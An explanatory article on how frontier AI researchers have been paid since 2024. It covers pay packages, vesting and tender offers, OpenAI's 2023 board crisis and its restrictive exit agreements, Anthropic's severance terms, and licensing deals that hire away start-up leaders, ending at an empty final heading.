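# Extreme pay and equity for frontier AI researchers since 2024, and what they do to loyalty

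## How frontier AI researchers are paid, and why the price rose

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and test the most capable AI models. Most work for a few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence group. The work already paid well before it became famous. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an early-2026 account of the hiring war, cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each when Google bought the lab in 2014. Top pay reached about $500,000 by 2017, and packages for senior engineers passed $700,000 around 2023.

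Pay has been far higher since 2024, with a few companies offering individuals tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's 2025 offers reached $300 million over four years, according to the same account. Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, have also made many less famous employees rich. Companies seldom publish what they pay individuals, so most of the large figures come from journalists' unnamed sources, recruiters or rivals. A figure may be an offer, a signed contract or the value of shares that nobody can yet sell.

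### The parts of a pay package

Salary is the best documented part of researchers' pay, because US employers must report it to the Department of Labor when they sponsor a foreign worker's visa. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) uses these filings to report base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists. *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (Ellis), a compilation of the same records, gives a median of $360,000 for 188 such posts in 2026. Anthropic paid research engineers up to $690,000 in 2025, according to *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025). The filings leave out bonuses and stock, which make up most of the pay.

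A signing bonus is cash for joining a company. Ordinary AI start-ups offer modest ones. Serval, for example, was trying to fill 100 engineering posts in the fall of 2026 and offered $30,000, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). Some of the largest bonuses come with a clawback, which requires employees who leave before an agreed date to repay part of the money. A retention bonus is cash for staying. OpenAI has reportedly paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

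The largest part of a researcher's pay is usually equity, meaning ownership in the company. A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share, which the company delivers once the employee meets certain conditions. It keeps some value as long as the share does. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. An option to buy at $100 is worth $50 if the share rises to $150, but exercising it would lose money if the share falls to $90. For years OpenAI used its own form of equity, the profit participation unit, which gave staff a claim on the future profits of its commercial arm instead of a share in it. The unit's value still followed the company's.

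Equity grants normally vest, or become the employee's own, over four years, and someone who leaves earlier loses whatever has not vested. Start-ups have traditionally added a "cliff", under which nothing vests for the first year, then a quarter of the grant vests at once and the rest follows in instalments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing the cliff. It adds that Elon Musk's lab xAI had made a similar change.

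OpenAI said it ended its one-year vesting cliff so that new staff could take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first equity, according to Nusca (2025) in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker (2025) sees a more commercial reason, which is that OpenAI now loses more when it misses a good candidate than when a recruit leaves after six months with a considerable sum.

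Vested shares in a private company are paper wealth until somebody buys them, and their value is quoted at the latest share price, before tax. Staff usually cash out through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors or back to the company at a set price. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) cites PitchBook figures showing that such sales reached a record $18.4 billion across the industry in 2025. The other route is a stock market listing, which normally brings a lock-up, a period in which staff and early investors may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up lets holders sell in stages over about a year, according to the prospectus details in *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026).

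An invented example shows how this affects a headline figure. A private lab offers a researcher a package that a newspaper would report as $40 million. It consists of a $500,000 annual salary, a $4 million signing bonus with a two-year clawback, a $2 million retention bonus due at the end of the second year, and $32 million of stock at the latest price, vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. The researcher leaves after exactly twelve months.

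| Part | Headline over four years | Kept after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2 million | $0.5 million in cash |
| Signing bonus | $4 million | $2 million in cash, after repaying half |
| Retention bonus | $2 million | nothing |
| Stock | $32 million | $8 million on paper |
| Total | $40 million | $2.5 million in cash, $8 million on paper |

The cash is about 6 per cent of the headline figure, before tax. If the researcher had left a month earlier, before the cliff, they would have lost all of the stock. With monthly vesting and no cliff, they would have kept about $7.3 million of it after those eleven months. The value of the $8 million in stock also depends on what the next buyer pays, so it would halve if the share price halved before a tender offer. The same headline figure is worth more at a listed company such as Meta, because staff can sell vested shares on the open market.

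### What ordinary researchers earn

The packages in the news belong to a few dozen people. For everyone else, the most useful figure is OpenAI's average stock-based pay, which was about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this figure and puts it at six times what Google was granting before it went public, adjusted for inflation. The average covers everyone from researchers to sales staff, and a few very large grants will have raised it, so the typical employee probably received less.

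Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures for yearly pay: around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher in AI, about $1 million for a mid-level researcher at a frontier lab, and more than $30 million for a star. The figure for stars is based on news reports and is only as reliable as they are.

Chinese pay is lower at most levels but has climbed just as abruptly. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) reported in late November, citing one recruiter, that a core researcher leaving the lab DeepSeek could expect rival employers to bid 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million at the rate used by ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The recruiter also said that core staff at DeepSeek, at Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and in ByteDance's model team often reach 10 million yuan a year, in cash and options, within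 three to five years of graduating. The jump began at the end of 2025, when a large company offered triple pay to the core staff of leading model start-ups and one of those start-ups raised its own staff's pay to match.

智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which also draws on recruiters and unnamed employees, gives a fuller picture. A handful of people at each Chinese lab receive more than 100 million yuan a year, and ten or twenty at each large company receive more than 10 million. Ordinary algorithm researchers, the largest group, earn 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $280,000 to $420,000). Doctoral interns in core areas get 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from an average of 10,000 a month two years earlier. ByteDance has also created a separate stock for its AI staff, with a stated price and chances to sell it back, which serves the same purpose as a tender offer.

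### Why a company would pay so much

Few people have experience building frontier models, because only a few companies own enough chips to provide it. Fortune (2026) puts the number of research scientists able to build today's most advanced language models at under 1,000. A recruiter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Both figures are estimates.

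Those people take with them what researchers call the recipe, which covers how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to follow and which tricks to use. Much of it comes from failed runs, and little of it is in published papers. 智能涌现 reports, for example, that Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024 for pay in the tens of millions of yuan. According to the report, his arrival soon brought ByteDance a breakthrough in multimodal models and laid the basis for its video model Seedance.

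Epoch AI uses the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect" to explain why the best-paid researcher earns thirty times as much as a good one, a gap that scarcity alone does not explain. Small differences in ability become large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several lesser workers cannot replace one better one. ChatGPT has almost a billion users on the same few models, so a small improvement reaches all of them at once.

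The second condition holds because compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, is limited. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments. A very good researcher draws useful insights from two of them, and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they would draw insights from the same two. By this reasoning, one researcher could be paid a hundred times as much as another while being only slightly better.

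The cost of those experiments turns judgement into money. One full run on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more than 100 million, by 智能涌现's account, so a run in the wrong direction wastes more than several researchers' salaries. American budgets are far larger. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Someone whose decisions made 1 per cent of that unnecessary would have saved about $89 million in six months. (This is generous to the researcher. Part of the spending serves customers, and credit for a saving rarely belongs to one person.)

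The buyer also has to consider where else the researcher might go. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies bid defensively, based on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. There is some direct evidence for this. An employee of a large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and approached them all. It encouraged those who would not move to found start-ups, and offered to find them investors. That only makes sense if the company benefits from the competitor's loss in itself. ByteDance reportedly keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that losing one does not stop the work. Bidding of this kind can far exceed any benefit to society, and Epoch AI compares it to what high-frequency traders spend to execute trades slightly faster.

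### Pay beside the data centre budget

The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, by 宁明亮Seerning's tally. A $100 million pay package is about one seven-thousandth of the 2026 figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's listing documents as showing compute commitments of roughly $800 billion for Anthropic alone. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that a company spending so much on hardware may as well spend a small percentage of that amount on the people who use it.

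The argument is sound for one star but weaker for a whole workforce. OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 works out at about $6 billion, or 46 per cent of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts the company's total costs that year at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Stock pay therefore came to more than a sixth of total costs and about a third of what OpenAI paid Microsoft. Paying in shares saves OpenAI cash but dilutes its other owners. The figures Epoch AI has assembled for Anthropic don't separate staff from other spending, so they don't allow the same comparison.

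### Whether the premium will last

宁明亮Seerning thinks much of this money is tied to the position rather than the person who holds it. Researchers need ability to be considered, but the extra millions go to those working on whatever is the tightest bottleneck at the moment. When the bottleneck moves, they lose the premium even if they are as good as before. The money behind it could also run short. Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed its operating cash flow, and bond issues by technology companies are up by about 70 per cent on the year. On this view, the warning signs are falling capital spending, persistently negative free cash flow, a slowdown in technology bonds and more expensive credit, all in the same quarter.

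Poaching should gradually ease the shortage, because researchers who change labs take their know-how with them, and eventually every lab will have it. Epoch AI nevertheless expects stars to earn still more, because more people will use AI and because research is turning into the management of large numbers of AI agents, where experience and judgement matter more.

Early evidence from China is mixed. Tech星球's recruiter says that only about ten companies in the country can now sustain pre-training and that vacancies for general-purpose model work fell noticeably in 2026. Middling candidates who would have had offers during the boom no longer get them, but pay for the best has kept rising. Demand has narrowed without collapsing, which fits a premium for a few scarce people better than a general bubble in AI wages, but it doesn't show how long they will stay scarce.

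This uncertainty makes the recipients' motives harder to read. A researcher who expects the premium to vanish has good reason to take it now, as a footballer does, even without any view about the future of AI. But many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and some think that wealth, status and influence will be hard to gain once it exists. Taking or keeping a lab job to secure those things beforehand is a positional motive, and from the outside it can look exactly like ordinary ambition. The questions about the people who accept this money are therefore whether they are seeking a place before AGI arrives, and to whom they feel loyal once their fortune is tied to a lab's shares.

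## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: a pending share sale and exit agreements that put equity at risk

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to take sides between their board and their chief executive while many of them were waiting to sell equity worth millions of dollars. They acted together to rescue the company, which they partly owned. Six months later, it emerged that OpenAI had been using that ownership against individuals who left, by asking them to promise lifelong silence in return for equity they had already earned.

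### The letter of November 2023

A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman return. They wrote that the directors "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). They said they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he was a director and had helped to remove Altman. Altman was back as chief executive on 22 November.

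Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer for employees' equity that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that Thrive still meant to go ahead, assuming it could lure him back. Nobody had wired any money yet, so the valuation was still a proposal and the employees' gains from the sale were unrealized.

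An earlier tender, completed in 2023, valued OpenAI at roughly $27 billion, according to The Information. A holding worth $1 million at that price would have been worth about $3.2 million at the new price, if it had risen in line with the company's value. According to Business Insider interviews summarised in Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary starting at about $300,000.

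Some signatories have said that money mattered to them. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. The same interviews suggest that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. Microsoft's promise to match salaries was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would pay people for the OpenAI equity they would lose by moving. Leaving would have made many signatories much poorer, so the letter made financial sense only as a way to get Altman back. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues more broadly that most employees preferred a conventional start-up to a slow and cautious laboratory, partly because the start-up's prospects would make their equity worth millions.

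The December sale can't explain why everybody signed, though. OpenAI had about 400 employees when the earlier tender closed and about 770 in November, so close to half of the November staff had probably joined within the year. If the one-year vesting cliff that OpenAI kept until 2025 applied to them, they had nothing to sell in December. They may have signed because of what their equity would be worth later, or for other reasons.

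One of those reasons was distrust of the board, which had explained very little. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, later testified that the board heard he and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An employee who got such a call from a boss they liked, and only a terse statement from directors they may hardly have known, could have sided with Altman without thinking about their shares.

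It is harder to assess friendship as a motive. Many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman replied to several with heart emojis. But if Altman returned as chief executive, he would be able to see who had joined in, and some staff told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few researchers who did not sign, has also described such pressure.

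Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left in 2024 when the company dissolved her team, gave the clearest account of fear. She testified that she supported Altman's return only because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart and end up inside Microsoft, according to a Business Insider court report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she had little reason to flatter Altman. But someone who has since become critical of a company may prefer to remember her support as reluctant.

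In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that nothing supported the financial explanation. A former employee who had signed the letter called this a lie and recalled many conversations among colleagues about how the crisis would affect the tender offer. But the same person said that many colleagues had not trusted Altman even then, and had signed because they thought the company would collapse if they didn't.

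Fear for the company is hard to separate from fear for one's equity, because OpenAI's collapse would have destroyed both the project and the value of the units. Each signature on the letter also made a mass departure more credible, which lowered the likely value of equity for anyone who stayed and gave the next person more reason to sign. More than 90 per cent of staff signed, leaving hardly any refusers to compare them with, and there is no public data on how much equity each signatory held. The tender probably made siding with the board more costly for longer-serving staff, but nearly all their other motives also favoured signing.

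The board lost even though it had full legal authority over its chief executive. In a 2026 paper, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter conclude that the staff's threat forced the directors to reverse course. Fried told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission" because Altman stayed, while the directors and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. The share sale went ahead in early 2024.

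### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In May 2024 Sutskever resigned, as did Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on keeping future AI systems under human control with him. Former colleagues said strikingly little about it. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, a Vox article of 17 May, that one reason was the agreements OpenAI presented to departing employees.

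OpenAI first sent departing employees a separation letter. Those with vested equity units had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. The release included a non-disparagement clause that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Another clause forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. In return, they kept only the equity that had already vested.

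The time to decide could be much shorter than 60 days. In a second article on 22 May, Vox, which had obtained hundreds of pages of documents, reported two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. One person asked for another week and was told that the deadline stood. Another asked for two weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people gave in. One who refused and took legal advice received a second set of papers. OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units, but unless he signed, he would not be "eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that the company arranged. He would have kept his units but had no easy way to sell them.

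OpenAI's authority for these threats came from three separate powers in the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled staff equity.

| Power | When OpenAI could use it | Result for the former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel equity for not signing | No signed release within 60 days | Loses the vested units |
| Cancel equity after a dismissal | At its own discretion, for anyone it had dismissed | Holding can fall to zero |
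| Choose who may sell in a tender offer | At its own discretion | Keeps the units but may be unable to sell them |

Non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Signing also made people personally liable, without any upper limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which traces the company's lifelong exit terms back to at least 2017. Someone who signed to protect $2 million of equity could in theory have owed more than that for one damaging interview.

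### What Altman said he knew, and how OpenAI backed down

Altman apologised on X the day after the first Vox article. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

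These statements are hard to reconcile with the documents. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, but OpenAI did not answer directly.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They show that he approved these powers thirteen months before he disowned them, but they don't quite prove that he knew about them, since chief executives sign long legal papers that they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) quotes an April 2025 court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and stated that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The declaration deserves attention because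 Markov made it to a court under his own name, but he was hardly a neutral observer, since he was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration formed part of a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

Within days, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and wrote to tell former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their earlier promises not to criticise the company, unless those promises were mutual.

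After its retreat, OpenAI still largely kept one of the three powers, the power to exclude people from tender offers. It did not promise to let critics, or people who had refused to sign, join future offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Former staff were at least eligible for the sale to SoftBank at the end of 2024, according to Goldman (2024) in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*.

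### One who refused and one who signed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said in a comment on the online forum LessWrong that his equity was hard to value but would probably have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put it at about $1.7 million, also a paper value.

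OpenAI's May 2024 promise covered people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo stood to keep his units after all. He could not have known that when he left, so his refusal is strong evidence that a researcher can value the freedom to speak above nearly everything his family owns, though it is weak evidence of how many others would do the same.

Jacob Hilton, another OpenAI researcher, had made the opposite choice about a year earlier. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduces, he wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". This is unusually direct evidence that the threat worked. No public count exists of how many others signed for the same reason. The terms did not silence everyone, since Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture within days of resigning.

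### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

On 4 June 2024, eleven days after that post, Hilton, Kokotajlo and eleven others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and few obligations to share what they know, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They added that confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

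The signatories asked companies for four commitments. The first, which dealt directly with the exit agreements, was not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. The second was to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and the third was to have a culture that tolerates open criticism. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

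All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. OpenAI had already withdrawn its threat to cancel vested equity, so the threat alone can't explain the difference. Current employees still had jobs and unvested equity to lose, and they had to go on working with the people they were criticising.

The following month The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the reward that US law offers to whistleblowers. This allegation was legally more serious than the one in the Vox articles, because federal rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the regulator, while a private promise not to criticise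 an employer may be lawful. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded with a stronger public emphasis on safety, soon faced a similar accusation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in mid-2024 that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements they were not allowed to mention. He had no evidence that the company had ever withheld vested equity.

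Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had never linked non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had come to see this as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

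Habryka replied beneath McCandlish's statement, objecting to the word "unclear". He said the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention the clause, and asked whether the claim was "a straightforward lie". In a further reply, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement of this kind (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, whatever the agreement said, although Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, such as those under mutual agreements. Habryka pressed him to confirm plainly that such agreements had existed.

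The two sides were close on the main fact. In his second answer and his decision to lift the secrecy, McCandlish came close to conceding that some agreements were confidential. If they were, his first description of them was too favourable to the company. His release was also narrower than the one OpenAI had offered. A former Anthropic employee could now reveal that they had made a non-disparagement promise, but that alone did not free them to criticise the company.

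But the financial pressure was much weaker. Severance pay is new money, often a few weeks' or months' salary, and someone who turns it down is no poorer than before. Three months' pay at a salary of $360,000 is $90,000, about a twentieth of what Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Under both companies' terms, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

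### Why control over a sale matters more than the size of a grant

The more unvested equity someone has, the stronger the company's hold on them generally is. Once equity has vested, its size gives the company a hold on the owner only if the company can still affect what they get for it.

Suppose a former researcher holds $2 million of vested equity, and publicly criticising the company would raise their chance of being excluded from the next tender offer from zero to 30 per cent. The expected cost of speaking is then up to $600,000 (30 per cent of $2 million), and could be less because someone who misses one sale may be able to sell later. A larger holding would raise that cost, but if the company cannot exclude anyone, the expected cost is zero however much equity the researcher holds.

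Excluding someone from a share sale also costs the company nothing, whereas a larger grant dilutes its other owners. The company can exclude people years after they leave, and it can repeat the threat before every sale. It can still truthfully say, as Altman did, that it has never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Hilton signed to protect his vested units, although there is no known case in which OpenAI cancelled any.

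In November 2023, the buyers held the same kind of control. Thrive was willing to proceed if Altman returned, so staff who wanted to sell had a reason to want him back, whatever they thought of him. Their holdings had been valuable for months, but the pending sale set a date and a condition for cashing them in. A stock market listing removes most of this control once the lock-up ends.

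## Licensing deals that hire a start-up's leaders and leave the company behind

In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, who never took them up. Four months later it hired almost everyone at Inflection, a smaller rival of OpenAI, without buying the company. Quartz reports that Microsoft paid $650 million in cash, which also gave it access to Inflection's models. 宁明亮Seerning splits this into a $620 million licence fee and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals, which Silicon Valley calls reverse acquihires. The largest, between Nvidia and the chip designer Groq, was reportedly worth $20 billion.

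### How the money reaches people

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays all the shareholders for their shares, and employees' unvested equity often vests early. In a licensing deal, the buyer pays the start-up a large sum for a licence to its technology, normally non-exclusive, and separately offers jobs to the founders and chief researchers. No shares change hands. The start-up still exists and can pay most of the money to its shareholders as a dividend.

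Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* explains how ordinary staff can easily miss out on this dividend. Young start-ups often pay people in options, and option holders become shareholders only after their options vest and they exercise them. Most option agreements speed up vesting if someone acquires the company, but in these licensing deals nobody acquires it.

Investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose a start-up has raised $500 million from such investors, owes $50 million and receives a licence fee of $650 million. After it repays the debt and the investors take their $500 million, $100 million is left to share out.

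Inflection's staff seem to have had a similar problem. An analysis by the venture firm Founder Collective found that early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment, while ordinary employees' options ended up worth almost nothing. The previous funding round had valued Inflection at $4 billion, about six times what Microsoft paid. Most of those employees did at least have new jobs at Microsoft.

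### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had developed. He and Daniel De Freitas, another Google engineer, founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. In August 2024 Google hired both back. Thirty of the start-up's roughly 130 employees, all from its research team, went with them, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

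Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included Shazeer's agreement to return to the company, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*. The Journal also reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

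Investors in Character.AI were to receive $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, which had valued the company at $1 billion. At that price, the whole company would have cost around $2.5 billion, close to what Google reportedly paid for a licence and about thirty people.

Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and then distributed ownership among the employees who stayed, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a summary of a Financial Times report. About a hundred people now owned a company with a popular product. But it had lost its research leaders, and it stopped building its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama.

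The employees' shares may now be worthless. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, with debts of more than $50 million according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. That offer is the opening bid in a sale, and the court approved the sale's rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so the employees will get nothing for their shares unless the sale raises more than the company owes.

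The founders' departure is not to blame for all of this. The chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and several families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the chatbots. The company might also have run out of money sooner without Google's fee. But the founders no longer depended on the company's survival. By January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on the settlement of those lawsuits, Shazeer was co-leading Google's flagship model, Gemini, and De Freitas was a research scientist at DeepMind.

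### Google and Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, made an AI tool for programmers. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy it for $3 billion, and its roughly 250 employees expected a payout. The deal's exclusivity period then expired, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025). On 11 July Google announced that it was hiring the founders, Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, and some of their team. About 40 other staff moved, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*.

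Unlike OpenAI's slightly higher offer, Google's reported $2.4 billion included "multiple years" of pay for the people it hired, according to EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding*, which cites The Information. That part was never available to Windsurf's other shareholders. TechCrunch's *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid* concluded that the deal was good for the founders and investors but did not benefit a large portion of the staff.

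At first it was unclear whether Windsurf employees with vested shares would be paid. A Carta commentator called it "beyond crass" to abandon employees for a comfortable job at Google, then softened that judgment in *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*. Even then, nobody outside the company seemed to know what would happen to unvested equity or to employees who had not reached their one-year cliff, a question the commentator thought affected most of the workforce.

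Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf three days after Google's announcement, including the product, the brand, the customers and the remaining staff. It waived every vesting cliff and fully accelerated vesting so that all employees shared in the proceeds, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Cognition did not disclose the price, but AllMind AI's *The whipsawing of Windsurf employees has left a bitter taste* gives an estimate of $300 million.

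A hypothetical employee who had joined eight months earlier with options on 0.1 per cent of Windsurf would have received $3 million from a $3 billion sale to OpenAI with accelerated vesting. This ignores tax, the cost of exercising the options and any priority for investors. After Google's deal, the employee had no vested options and so no claim on the licence fee. Cognition's terms vested the whole grant, but 0.1 per cent of $300 million is only $300,000. The actual payments may have followed another formula, but accelerated vesting could not replace the money that had already gone elsewhere, which was most of it.

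### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia announced its deal with Groq on 24 December 2025. Groq designs chips for running AI models, and investors had valued it at nearly $7 billion that autumn. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) and several other outlets put the deal at about $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, went to Nvidia along with its president and about 90 per cent of its staff.

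Sources close to the deal told Axios how Groq's employees would be paid:

| Employees | Vested shares | Unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 of those moving to Nvidia | Cash | Cash, with vesting accelerated |
| Others moving to Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock of equal value, which vests on a schedule |
| Those staying at Groq | Paid out | A package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company |

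Groq also dropped the vesting cliff for anyone who had been there less than a year, so the newest staff received something at once. These terms were far better than those most Windsurf employees faced on the day of Google's announcement, although the two deals had the same legal form. Most of the engineers who moved to Nvidia had to stay there to collect the value of equity they had been earning at Groq, so such a deal can also transfer a start-up's hold on its staff to another company.

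The company they left has kept going, and by August 2026 it had raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). That suggests the stake given to those who stayed has some value, though Nvidia was itself one of the investors in the round.

In the same month, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, a start-up that makes AI models for programming. It also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invested $1 billion in the remaining company, at a valuation of $12 billion. This time the three founders stayed with the start-up. Poolside told its investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an "acquihire", and that the company planned to distribute the $6 billion to them by the end of 2027.

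### What founders and staff owe each other

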